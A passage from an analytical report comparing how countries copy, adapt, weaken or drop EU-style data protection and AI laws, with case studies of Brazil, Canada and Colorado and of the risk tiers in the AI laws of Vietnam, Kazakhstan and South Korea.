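| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| US and German tax rules with no known connection | 0.926 | 0.795 |

Two data protection laws picked at random are thus about as close as the first American copyright act is to its English model. McNicholas and Crum also found more near-copies than at any earlier time, with about 14% of pairs below their Jaccard threshold for close similarity but only 1.4% below the cosine one. The laws cluster by region more than they converge on the European text, which suggests that many legislators worked from a neighbour's version. Even neighbours differ on important points. For example, Zambia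 requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of sensitive data, but Zimbabwe does not.

McNicholas and Crum found that the most similar pairs of data protection laws were on average only three and a half years apart, compared with 28 years or more for bills of rights. They conclude that many legislatures imitated a law without waiting to see how it worked.

### Are the copies enforced?

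No measure of enforcement is as good as these measures of text. In *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, Sonnenberg scored the legislation of seven countries and found Ghana's and Brazil's closest to the GDPR and lowest in "enforcement intensity". Sonnenberg suggests that a foreign system is hard to enforce after a country adopts it into its own law. But the scores cover only the written law, so they don't measure what regulators did. China scored highest, though Sonnenberg adds that in reality it must rank lowest in protection because the law does not bind the state.

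Saliou quotes Clarisse Girot, an expert on Asian data law, who called the GDPR "disproportionate" for countries that try to absorb decades of European rule-making in a few years. The GDPR demands impact assessments, certification and codes of conduct that neither their companies nor their authorities have the means to carry out. *When Data Protection Fails to Protect* (2026), a study of Bangladesh, cites research from Latin America, Africa and Asia that found local politics, institutional capacity and ideas about the state changed what the borrowed rules meant.

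In June 2026 two legal scholars, Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Kenya, applied this experience to AI. Their article ran in The Conversation and was republished as allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) and Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026). They accept that Africa needs AI legislation but argue that earlier technology laws there remain largely unenforced. Many countries, they write, passed data protection laws but set up no oversight body, or set one up without the resources to act. The draft AI laws of Kenya and Ethiopia use the EU's risk-based approach, and they expect such laws to remain aspirations too.

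Yilma and Mutung'u also object to the copying itself. European rules assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, and African drafters have seldom asked whether their own countries have these. Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to first find out how companies and public agencies in their countries use AI, who controls the data and who bears the harm. In the meantime, they would consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

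The part of this argument about missing authorities is becoming out of date. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard maintained by Mutung'u's own research centre, CIPIT, showed 44 African countries with data protection laws and 37 with operational authorities in April 2026. Some of those authorities impose penalties. *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (WeeTracker, 2026) reports that Uganda obtained its first criminal conviction under its data law in July 2025 and jailed a director of a digital lender, and that Nigeria's data protection commission fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) cites a much larger Nigerian fine, $220 million against Meta, imposed by the country's competition and consumer protection agency, which did not have to wait for a new data regulator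 to become established.

Still, a list of penalties does not show how often violations are punished, and an "operational" authority may have only a handful of staff, so Yilma and Mutung'u could be right that most violations go unpunished. They suggest that copying is "perhaps" the reason, but they do not compare how well governments enforce copied and home-grown laws. If a government enforces its own tax and labour laws no better than its copied data law, the cause is a weak state, and a more original AI law would be enforced just as poorly.

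### A copy that works

Brazil is the best counterexample. Its general data protection law follows the GDPR closely, and chance played a part in its adoption, much as Watson would have expected. Rafael Zanatta of the think tank Data Privacy Brasil told Swift that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' data, created an opening in 2018, just as the GDPR took effect. He believes that Congress found time to vote only because Belgium had knocked Brazil out of the World Cup. By then, legal scholars in Brazil, Portugal and Spain had been exchanging ideas about data protection for years, so Brazil already had people who could use the law.

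The law then moved slowly through the four steps of taking hold. The president signed it in August 2018, the directors of the new authority took office in late 2020, and the authority imposed its first fine, on a small telemarketing company, in July 2023. That fine came almost five years after enactment. The typical gap between the near-copies that McNicholas and Crum found was shorter, so a country that copied Brazil's law after the typical gap would have had no fines to learn from.

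In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models, and Meta suspended some of its AI features in the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta had agreed to notify users and make it easier to object. This is evidence of changed conduct that the de facto Brussels effect does not explain, because Meta had already paused the same plan in the EU but went ahead in Brazil until the authority intervened.

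In 2026 the EU recognised Brazil's data protection as adequate, which allows personal data to flow there from Europe without extra safeguards. Before making such a decision, the European Commission must examine, under the GDPR, whether the country has an independent authority that functions effectively. The Commission has diplomatic reasons to be generous, but it examines how the law works in practice as well as what it says.

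Berkowitz and his co-authors classified Brazil as an unreceptive transplant because of how it adopted European law in the nineteenth century. Sonnenberg scored it near the bottom for enforcement. Neither assessment would have led anyone to expect that Brazil's regulator could make Meta change its plans.

### Conditions to look for in an AI law

The evidence suggests that four conditions make a borrowed law more likely to take hold. No clean experiment supports any of them, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

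| Condition | What to look for in a country's AI law | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Local demand | People or organisations with a grievance that the law lets them pursue, and a usable way to complain | Central to the transplant theory, though Berkowitz and colleagues never measured it directly. Brazil fits. |
| Adaptation | Changes that lawmakers made for stated local reasons, after comparing alternatives | Four countries in the transplant study, Japan being the clearest |
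| Trained staff | Officials, judges and lawyers who have worked with similar rules, or money to train them before the duties begin | The familiarity test in the same study, and the scholarly exchanges before Brazil's law |
| A working regulator | A body with a budget, legal powers and a record of decisions, including some against powerful parties | The data protection record in Brazil and Nigeria |

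A government can also change a borrowed law to protect itself. Saliou reports that Tunisia modelled its data protection law on the French one but exempted public bodies from obligations on processing data. Such an exemption fits local conditions in that it suits the people in power, but it leaves citizens without protection against the state. It should count as adaptation only if its drafters can name a local problem that it solves for someone other than the exempted body.

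As with Kahn-Freund's test, anyone using the list should assess a country before looking at its enforcement record.

Even a country that meets all four conditions would find AI law harder to apply than data protection law. A data authority can begin with a few investigators and some complaints, but the EU's high-risk tier also depends on standards and certifiers that the EU itself still largely lacks. Brazil could also hope that enforcing its data law would earn it an adequacy decision from the EU. The AI Act contains no equivalent, so pressure to enforce a copied AI law will have to come mainly from within the country.

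## Why countries adopt, weaken or drop EU-style AI rules

Governments in Latin America, Asia and the EU's neighbourhood have drafted laws similar to the AI Act, although copying it does not get them an equivalent of an adequacy decision. A few narrowed or dropped their laws before officials had enforced any of the duties in them.

The usual explanation for the spread of EU-style AI rules is the Brussels effect, a theory developed by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because making a second version of a product would cost more (the de facto form), or other legislatures may write similar rules (the de jure form). The theory has five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, firms that cannot escape those rules by moving away, and a product that is hard to split into European and non-European versions. The EU market for AI is easily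 large enough, but AI products are only sometimes hard to split in this way.

### What each route carries

The AI Act covers foreign companies if the output of their systems is used in the EU. A firm in Lima that ranks job applicants for an employer in Madrid will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. Whether Peruvian employers then get the same product depends on the cost of making a second version. For a general-purpose model that cost is very high, so a developer will usually document and test one model and sell it worldwide. Software made to order, however, already differs for each customer. A banned use can't be adapted to comply, but a company that stops selling emotion recognition to French employers can still sell it to Brazilian ones.

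Companies can also split the market by holding products back from Europe. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* cites Apple's warning that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, could delay its AI features there. The report comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Market access therefore changes how some firms behave, but it does not give a rejected applicant in Lima a right to complain or an authority to hear the complaint.

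A legislature that imitates a foreign law adopts only its text. According to ITIF, Turkey's draft AI law uses the EU's risk classes, and Peru's law of July 2023 also classifies systems by risk. Peru acted almost a year before the EU finished its own law, so it can't have learned from the EU law's results. India and South Africa have so far preferred existing law and sector-specific rules to copying the EU.

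A country that wants to join the EU has much less choice. Candidates must adopt the whole body of EU law by the time they join, and the Commission reports on their progress every year. For the AI Act, this means setting up the authorities it requires as well as adopting its text. Ukraine's digital ministry announced in 2023 that it would begin with voluntary tools, to give companies time to prepare, and then introduce a law modelled on the AI Act. The pressure lasts only as long as membership is a realistic prospect. Turkey is also a candidate, but its negotiations have been stalled since 2018, so its draft AI law is closer to ordinary imitation.

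Trade agreements could spread one of the Act's institutions, the certifier, to other countries. Article 39 allows certifiers in a non-EU country to work as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with that country. The EU already has agreements with Japan, Australia and several other countries on certifying other products. A country whose laboratories certified AI under such an agreement would gain people who know how to assess high-risk systems, even if its parliament never adopted the "high-risk" category.

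Technical standards spread mostly through contact between engineers. The political scientist Ben Crum points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) that the European standards organisations coordinate their work through transatlantic and global networks. Influence therefore runs in both directions. Colorado's first AI statute named the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as one benchmark for a company's risk management. A standard can shape what firms do in a place that has copied little else, but somebody local still has to check whether firms follow it.

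A treaty can spread principles for governing AI without spreading the EU's specific rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must uphold principles such as equality and transparency, provide remedies and oversight, and have a way of managing risks. For private companies, they can apply the convention's duties directly or pursue the same aims by other means. The convention has no list of high-risk uses and requires no conformity assessment, so a country could ratify it and still have an AI law very different from the EU's.

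### Product safety without the rights

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the AI Act could become a model for the world and thereby weaken the rights it is supposed to protect.

Their argument starts from the fact that the EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to. They have given it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but they have given it a broad power to harmonise the rules of the internal market. The drafters therefore wrote a law about products that firms put on the market, and added fundamental rights to the things those products must not endanger.

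Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a lift cable, but it works badly for injuries nobody can quantify, such as an affront to dignity, and for small injuries that matter only when they add up. If a recruitment program slightly lowered the score of everyone from one district, few applicants could show that they had missed out on a job because of it, but after ten years of hiring, almost nobody from the district might hold a better-paid post.

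Almada and Radu also doubt that providers or private standards organisations, which decide what the Act's general requirements mean in software, have the legitimacy to settle questions about rights. They add that a wrong interpretation could last for years, because large systems are slow to change.

They then examined the conditions for a Brussels effect and expected a limited one, strongest for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Companies and their customers abroad would treat conformity with a European standard as evidence that rights were protected. Legislatures without enough technical experts might leave the difficult work to the EU and copy the gaps in its law along with the text.

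Inside the EU, data protection and discrimination law fill part of the gap, and Article 86 of the final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. A country that copies only the technical requirements omits most of these protections, so the argument is stronger for countries that borrow the rules than for the EU itself. It is weaker as a prediction of what parliaments will do, because most countries do not share the EU's limited powers and can simply add rights to the borrowed text. Almada and Radu acknowledge this, and think the damage is more likely to come from company practice than from legislation.

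They were also worried about the Council of Europe's convention, then still under negotiation. The member states had authorised the Commission in 2022 to negotiate for the EU, and its draft instructions called for a risk-based treaty that was compatible with the AI Act and open to technical standards and certification. The final convention requires risk management, but it kept its general principles and did not adopt the AI Act's risk tiers or certifiers. The EU therefore exported less of its model than they had feared.

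### An imposition, or a local law with European parts

ITIF criticizes copying from the opposite side, calling the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries adopt rules that the EU wrote for a rich market, without having had a say in them, because they fear losing trade. Local companies, it says, then struggle with costs that large foreign companies can absorb. Its most concrete example is Brazil, where the data protection law created demand for privacy technology. In 2021, the number of Western firms selling it there rose from none to 17, compared with four Brazilian firms.

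ITIF also complains that the AI Act neither weighs benefits against risks nor classifies systems case by case. It would prefer flexible rules that countries develop with their neighbours. As a model, it recommends an Asia-Pacific arrangement in which privacy regulators help each other with enforcement while each country keeps its own law.

The worry about cost is serious for any country whose regulator has little money, although many of ITIF's figures, such as an average fall in profits of 8.1%, measure the GDPR's effect on European companies and are a poor guide to what a copied AI law would cost in Peru. The evidence of coercion is much weaker. ITIF's main example of leverage, the adequacy decision, belongs to data law, and the same report argues that other countries now have little incentive to conform on AI. If that is right, the parliaments that copied the AI Act had some other reason.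 ITIF also lists Brazil among the countries that adopted GDPR-style rules without an adequacy decision, but the EU has since granted it one.

Supporters of Brazil's AI bill deny that it is a copy of the EU's rules. A commission of jurists appointed by the Senate prepared the first draft in 2022, combining EU-style risk tiers with a chapter of rights for people affected by AI systems. Those people could ask for an explanation, contest a decision and, in serious cases, have a person review it. The dispute over human review predates the bill. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause of the data protection law that would have required it, and campaigners have tried to restore the clause ever since. The bill's supporters also point to police use of face recognition, which they say leads to wrongful arrests, mainly of Black Brazilians.

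This can reasonably be called adaptation, because the drafters changed the model for reasons they could state and people outside the government wanted the change. It also answers Almada and Radu's argument, at least on paper, but not ITIF's point about cost, since a bill that adds rights to the European tiers requires more of companies and regulators than the tiers alone.

### Learning from one another

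Crum doubts that the AI Act will set a world standard. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed for problems that many governments face and none knows how to solve. In this theory, each government tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and copies selectively. Their policies may converge if something proves effective, but may stay different where circumstances differ.

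Part of Crum's case concerns the market. The GDPR spread worldwide largely through a few platforms whose networks cross borders, which made a separate European service impractical. Crum thinks AI applications are more like plug-in components. Customers can replace one model with another, and a carmaker or medical supplier adapts the system to each country anyway. Governments are also major customers, so they can write their own requirements into contracts.

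Of the EU AI Act's 113 articles, 44 deal with high-risk systems, and they mostly prescribe procedures. A company has to document and justify its choices, but it keeps a good deal of freedom in what it chooses. Crum suspects that either this high-risk scheme or the centralised one for general-purpose models will eventually dominate. He thinks other countries may well copy the Act's clear parts, especially the bans, but doubts they will adopt a structure that the EU itself has not settled.

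Crum disagrees with Almada and Radu less about the bans than it may appear. A company has no commercial reason to apply an EU ban outside the EU, but a legislature can easily copy one. Their larger disagreement is about how easily AI products can be split into EU and non-EU versions. Crum's account fits recruitment software and medical devices, while Almada and Radu's fits the large underlying models, which a few companies supply to customers around the world.

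Experimentalism, however, depends on governments learning from one another's results, and the EU's postponed high-risk duties have not produced any yet. A careful government might therefore wait or pass a narrower law. Canada, Colorado and Brazil have each done one or the other, but for reasons that had little to do with evidence from Europe.

### Telling the causes apart

People often conflate several causes when they explain why EU-style AI laws failed. If opponents objected to the laws because they were foreign, they would accept similar duties that were no longer associated with Europe. If company lobbying were responsible, the cuts should match what companies had asked for. A bill can also fail for procedural reasons without anyone voting against it, for instance when a parliamentary session ends.

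If American pressure leads governments to weaken their AI rules, concessions should follow threats. That pressure increased sharply in 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement that China and all the EU member states supported. In August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Crum reports that this kind of pressure, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act.

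### Canada: a bill that lapsed

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left ministers to define that term later. An official in the industry ministry would have enforced it, although that ministry also promotes the AI industry. Civil society groups complained that the government had barely consulted anyone before drafting it, and companies complained that they could not tell what it would require.

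In late 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose systems, partly to bring the text closer to the EU's. The parliamentary committee never finished considering them. From late September 2024, a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House of Commons. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was suspended until March. Under Canadian procedure, the suspension ended the session and all unfinished government bills lapsed.

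The bill died for procedural reasons two weeks before Trump took office, so his administration did not kill it. The draft was so incomplete that it had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, which contributed to its failure. The government elected in April 2025 could have reintroduced the bill, so procedure does not explain why it stayed dead. In June, the new government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. That same month, Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. This shows that the government would give up a digital policy under American pressure, but Canadian companies also disliked the AI bill, and either American pressure or their opposition would have been enough to stop the government from reviving it.

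Canada's surviving rules are older or weaker than the bill. Since 2019, a directive has required federal departments to rate their automated decision systems at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Canada designed these risk tiers itself, but they apply only to the federal government. Companies have a voluntary code on generative AI from 2023. In February 2025, five weeks after the bill lapsed, Canada also signed the Council of Europe's convention, which suggests that it did not object to European rules as such.

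### Colorado: a law that shrank

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 had a similar core to the EU's, though it was not a direct copy. It classed systems as high-risk if they played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and a few other matters. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, notify the people concerned, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

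Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with a letter listing his reservations. He feared the Act would burden companies and add to a patchwork of state laws, and he asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. A first attempt failed in May 2025. At a special session that August, negotiators could not agree on how developers and deployers should share liability, so the legislature only delayed the start date to 30 June 2026. A working group convened by Polis then agreed on a replacement. In May 2026 the legislature repealed the original Act and passed a narrower law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

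The federal government was late to oppose Colorado's Act. A December 2025 executive order singled out the Act on the theory that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the Act, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side.

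Colorado had already tried to revise the Act and had postponed it before the executive order. The order did not start Colorado's retreat from the Act, though it probably made the old Act harder to defend. Under the US constitution, the president can't repeal a state statute by decree. Congress could override one, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Industry lobbying explains more of the retreat. Technology companies had opposed the Act from the beginning, and the governor shared many of their objections. The Act's resemblance to European law played little part in the debate.

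Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps the notice, the explanation of unfavourable decisions, the chance to correct wrong data and the human review. This is the reverse of what Almada and Radu had expected, which was that the technical requirements would spread to other jurisdictions without the protection of rights.

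This suits companies, which had objected most to liability and paperwork. It also suits a state without a specialised AI regulator, because a person who receives no explanation will usually notice. But without the assessments, bias is harder to detect, because a rejected applicant sees only her own case and cannot tell whether the program marks down everyone from her district. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, but somebody has to find the pattern before anyone can sue over it.

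### Brazil: a bill that waits

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 passed the Senate in December 2024. To get it through, the rapporteur (the senator responsible for the text) removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. Large platforms lobbied for that change, but conservative senators who feared censorship also wanted it, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved by itself.

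The bill then stalled in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Motta said that the rapporteur had not finished his text, that other business was blocking the agenda and that the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate. Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026).

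The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still promoting his digital agenda in late August, in the middle of the election campaign (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). On 1 October, three days before the first round of voting, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

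Brazil's constitution also lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies, so a senator's bill that gives new tasks to federal regulators invites a legal challenge. The government sent Congress its own bill on AI governance in December 2025 to address this. Adopting an EU-style regulator can therefore cause legal problems that adopting EU-style risk tiers would not.

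Parts of the bill's programme have also appeared in other bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, with transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The committee also approved a bill that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Committee approval does not make either bill law. The AI rules that companies had to follow during the campaign came from the Superior Electoral Court, and Startupi describes them as immediate and severe. The court already had power over campaigns, so it did not need to wait for Congress.

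Motta's procedural reasons were real, but the leaders of a parliament also decide which bills to make time for. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a new division of Brazil's competition authority, CADE, would investigate large digital companies and prepare special obligations for them, and CADE's existing tribunal would make the final decisions. The government named Germany, Japan and Britain as examples of countries with such laws, while Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara aprova projeto dos mercados digitais para regular big techs* (2026) compares the bill to the EU's model.

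This vote makes it less likely that the AI bill stalled because deputies object to foreign law or fear the United States. A Chamber that objected to foreign law probably would not have passed a bill that resembles so many foreign laws. The United States had already announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025 and opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's treatment of American digital companies. The competition bill targets such companies more directly than the AI bill does, but the deputies still passed it. They also rejected amendments that would have protected the companies. One would have allowed CADE to impose the special regime only on a company it had already convicted of breaking competition law, and another would have given Congress the final say.

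The competition bill had some practical advantages over the AI bill. It came from the president's government, which avoided the constitutional problem, and its new division would belong to an established authority. It also has fewer potential opponents because it targets a few very large companies, while the AI bill would impose duties on banks, hospitals, employers, police forces and ministries across the country. Kahn-Freund's advice to ask which organised groups would resist a borrowed law helps explain this difference, though only in hindsight. Now that the elections are over, it will become clear in the new year whether the AI bill was delayed by a crowded agenda or by its opponents.

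## What happens to the risk tiers in another country's statute

Canada and Colorado dropped or cut down their AI laws before anyone had applied them, and Brazil has not decided. Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, South Korea's on 22 January and Vietnam's on 1 March. Like the EU's law, each places heavier duties on the more dangerous AI systems, but the three laws define those systems differently. For example, a bank might use the same model to score loan applicants in all three countries. Korea's statute explicitly lists loan screening, Vietnam's rules cover the model only if no loan officer approves its decisions, and in Kazakhstan its risk class depends on what would happen if it broke down.

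### From a pyramid to a statute

The European Commission summarizes the AI Act in four risk tiers, but the Act never defines "limited" or "minimal" risk. Those names come from a pyramid in the Commission's explanatory material, and Vietnam and Kazakhstan wrote something like that pyramid into law.

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has three risk tiers. A high-risk system is one that could do significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, to organisations, or to the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made. Everything else is low-risk. The bans are in a separate article, so there is no tier for unacceptable systems.

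Vietnam's medium tier corresponds to the EU's transparency duties but requires more paperwork. In the EU, the provider of an ordinary customer-service chatbot must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. In Vietnam, the provider must also compile a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before the chatbot goes into service. Chatbots are much more common than surgical robots, so most of the ministry's notifications will probably come from this tier.

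The Vietnamese law condenses several long EU articles on high-risk systems into a few lines. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The law has no separate accuracy requirement like the EU's Article 15. Its definition of an AI system is much closer to the European wording, including the statement that a system may show "adaptiveness after deployment". The EU took most of that definition from the OECD.

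### Vietnam's list of systems that act alone

The general definition of high risk would be hard to apply by itself, so Vietnam's law requires the Prime Minister to issue a list. That list, *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), has applied since 15 August. It contains 46 entries in six sectors and marks which systems need a certificate from an outside body. Providers of the others can assess conformity themselves or hire someone to do it.

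| Sector | Entries | Entries that need outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 |
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 |
| Court proceedings | 1 | 1 |

Twenty-five of the transport entries, more than half of the whole list, concern aviation. They are very detailed, with separate entries for refuelling instructions, runway debris and boarding gate allocation. The EU's Act, by contrast, leaves aircraft and most air traffic equipment to aviation law and applies hardly any of its own high-risk duties to them directly.

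The headings roughly match Vietnam's government ministries. Vietnam merged its transport ministry into the Ministry of Construction in 2025, so the transport section includes water supply, drainage, street lighting and files that the construction ministry handles. The same reorganisation created a Ministry of Ethnic and Religious Affairs. The Decision gives no reasons for its choices, but the simplest explanation for the uneven list is that ministries proposed systems from their own fields and some were more thorough than others.

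The list omits recruitment, migration and elections, all of which are in the EU's Annex III. It covers policing only in marginal cases, such as systems that spot offences at transport hubs. A company selling software for sorting job applications in Hanoi would therefore probably classify it as low-risk. The company could not be completely sure, because the general definition also covers significant damage to people's rights, and the authorities can demand a new classification if they find a discrepancy.

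About 32 of the 46 entries on the Vietnamese list apply only if no person approves or checks what the system does. An AI system that closes runways in bad weather is high-risk if it acts without the approval of the aviation meteorological authority. One that stops someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud is high-risk if nobody verifies the suspicion first. A provider or user can therefore take such a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person to approve or check its actions. The EU instead requires human oversight once a system is classed as high-risk.

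Vietnam's list mostly treats a person's presence as a sufficient safeguard, though some entries require the person's approval to be "independent". A country with few inspectors might sensibly start by regulating machines that act alone, because a mistake is more dangerous if nobody can catch it. But people tend to accept what a machine recommends, especially when they have many cases to get through. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses this tendency, called automation bias, by requiring providers to help human overseers stay aware of it.

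Most surprisingly, the certification column lists only the provider's own assessment for an autopilot that can change an aircraft's course in an emergency without asking the pilot, presumably because aviation authorities already certify aircraft. The law requires outside certification for one type of surgical robot, large-scale biometric identification in public-interest lawsuits, and four systems in ethnic and religious affairs. Those four make final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies, cut off benefits, distribute budget money, or classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes.

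These entries have no close European model. Vietnam officially recognises 54 ethnic groups and directs many public programmes at minority areas, so a faulty eligibility system could do harm that the drafters of Annex III had less reason to consider. This looks like the kind of adaptation that Berkowitz and his co-authors associated with better legal institutions, even if Vietnam's drafters did not explain it.

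### Kazakhstan's outage test

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also has three tiers, based on what could happen if a system's operation were disrupted or stopped. If a minimal-risk system failed, the consequences would be slight. Failure of a medium-risk system could make its users less effective and cause them moral harm or financial loss. Failure of a high-risk system could cause an emergency or seriously affect defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. The system's owner decides which tier applies.

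This test gives a sensible result for software that balances an electricity grid, because a sudden stop could leave a city without power. It works badly for a recruitment program that rejects every applicant over fifty, because the program does its damage while running and switching it off would end the damage. The statute's Russian word for "disruption", *narushenie*, can also mean a malfunction, so the program might still qualify if it rejected people because of a software fault, but it would not qualify if it was doing what its owner wanted.

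The test most likely comes from Kazakhstan's own law on computer security. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Cybersecurity* (2015) defines "critically important digital objects" by what would happen if their operation were disrupted or stopped. It lists almost the same consequences, in the same order: emergencies, then harm to defence, security, international relations and the economy. The present wording dates from January 2026, two months after the AI law, but the category is older. IEA's *Law № 418-V. on the field of informatisation*, a summary last updated in April 2025, describes heat, electricity and gas supply as critically important objects under the same statute, then called the informatisation law.

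The procedure has the same origin. Owners must classify their AI systems under the rules for classifying "information technology objects", and the version of the informatisation law on zakonpravo.kz provides for those rules. The outage test makes sense in computer security, where someone deciding which servers to protect first needs to know what would happen if each one failed. Kazakhstan's drafters seem to have kept the European idea of sorting AI by risk and used a sorting method their officials already knew.

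Under Kazakhstan's AI law, high-risk systems must meet the information-security requirements for state systems only if they have separately received critical-infrastructure status or feed state databases. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks* reported more broadly that the state would treat high-risk systems as critical infrastructure. The definitions of "high-risk" and "critical infrastructure" overlap so much, however, that many systems will probably meet both.

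These are the tiers as parliament adopted them in November 2025. An amending law of 24 June 2026 changes the clauses on tiers, audits and state support, according to a note in Kazakhstan's Russian text of the AI law. All three clauses use terms from the old informatisation law, so the amendment may mainly align them with the Digital Code, which, according to Moore Kazakhstan, took effect on 12 July 2026.

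Kazakhstan also grades systems by autonomy. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system decides for itself, but people can correct or cancel the decision. In a high-autonomy system they cannot, either because the design excludes it or because it is technically impossible. The scale reflects an interest in human approval similar to Vietnam's, but it has much less effect because the law attaches no particular duties to the two lower grades and leaves the rules for the highest to other laws. The law also does not connect autonomy with risk, so a system that nobody can overrule could be classed as minimal-risk if nobody would be affected when it stopped working.

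Even Kazakhstan's definition of AI closely resembles the one in Russia's national AI strategy, not the EU's. It defines AI as an ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results that match or exceed those of human thought. A comparison on the legal website Mondaq found the definitions in an earlier Kazakh draft overly general and vague beside the EU's. Kazakhstan therefore had at least two foreign models to draw on, as well as its own computer-security law.

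### Korea's three tracks

Korea's AI Basic Act regulates high-impact AI, generative AI and high-performance AI as separate categories instead of ranking systems by risk, and one system can belong to more than one category. A chatbot that interviews loan applicants and evaluates their answers could be both generative and high-impact.

High-impact AI is the nearest equivalent of the EU's high-risk class. A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a field the Act lists. The ten named fields include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, the assessment of school pupils, and decisions about public services. Another covers judgments and evaluations that seriously affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and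 loan screening. The government can add fields by presidential decree.

This list overlaps with Annex III much more than Vietnam's does, although it leaves out migration, elections and the work of judges. The duties also resemble the EU's. Companies must manage risks, prepare to explain results as far as technology allows, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records of what they have done. The Act does not require them to pass a conformity assessment before they start, but it encourages them to seek certification and to assess the effect on fundamental rights. It also directs public bodies to prefer products that have undergone such an impact assessment.

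Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label its output. The high-performance track covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on general-purpose models. An ordinary credit-scoring model is trained with far less computation than that. The implementing decree adds further conditions for the track. Developers of models that meet them all must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

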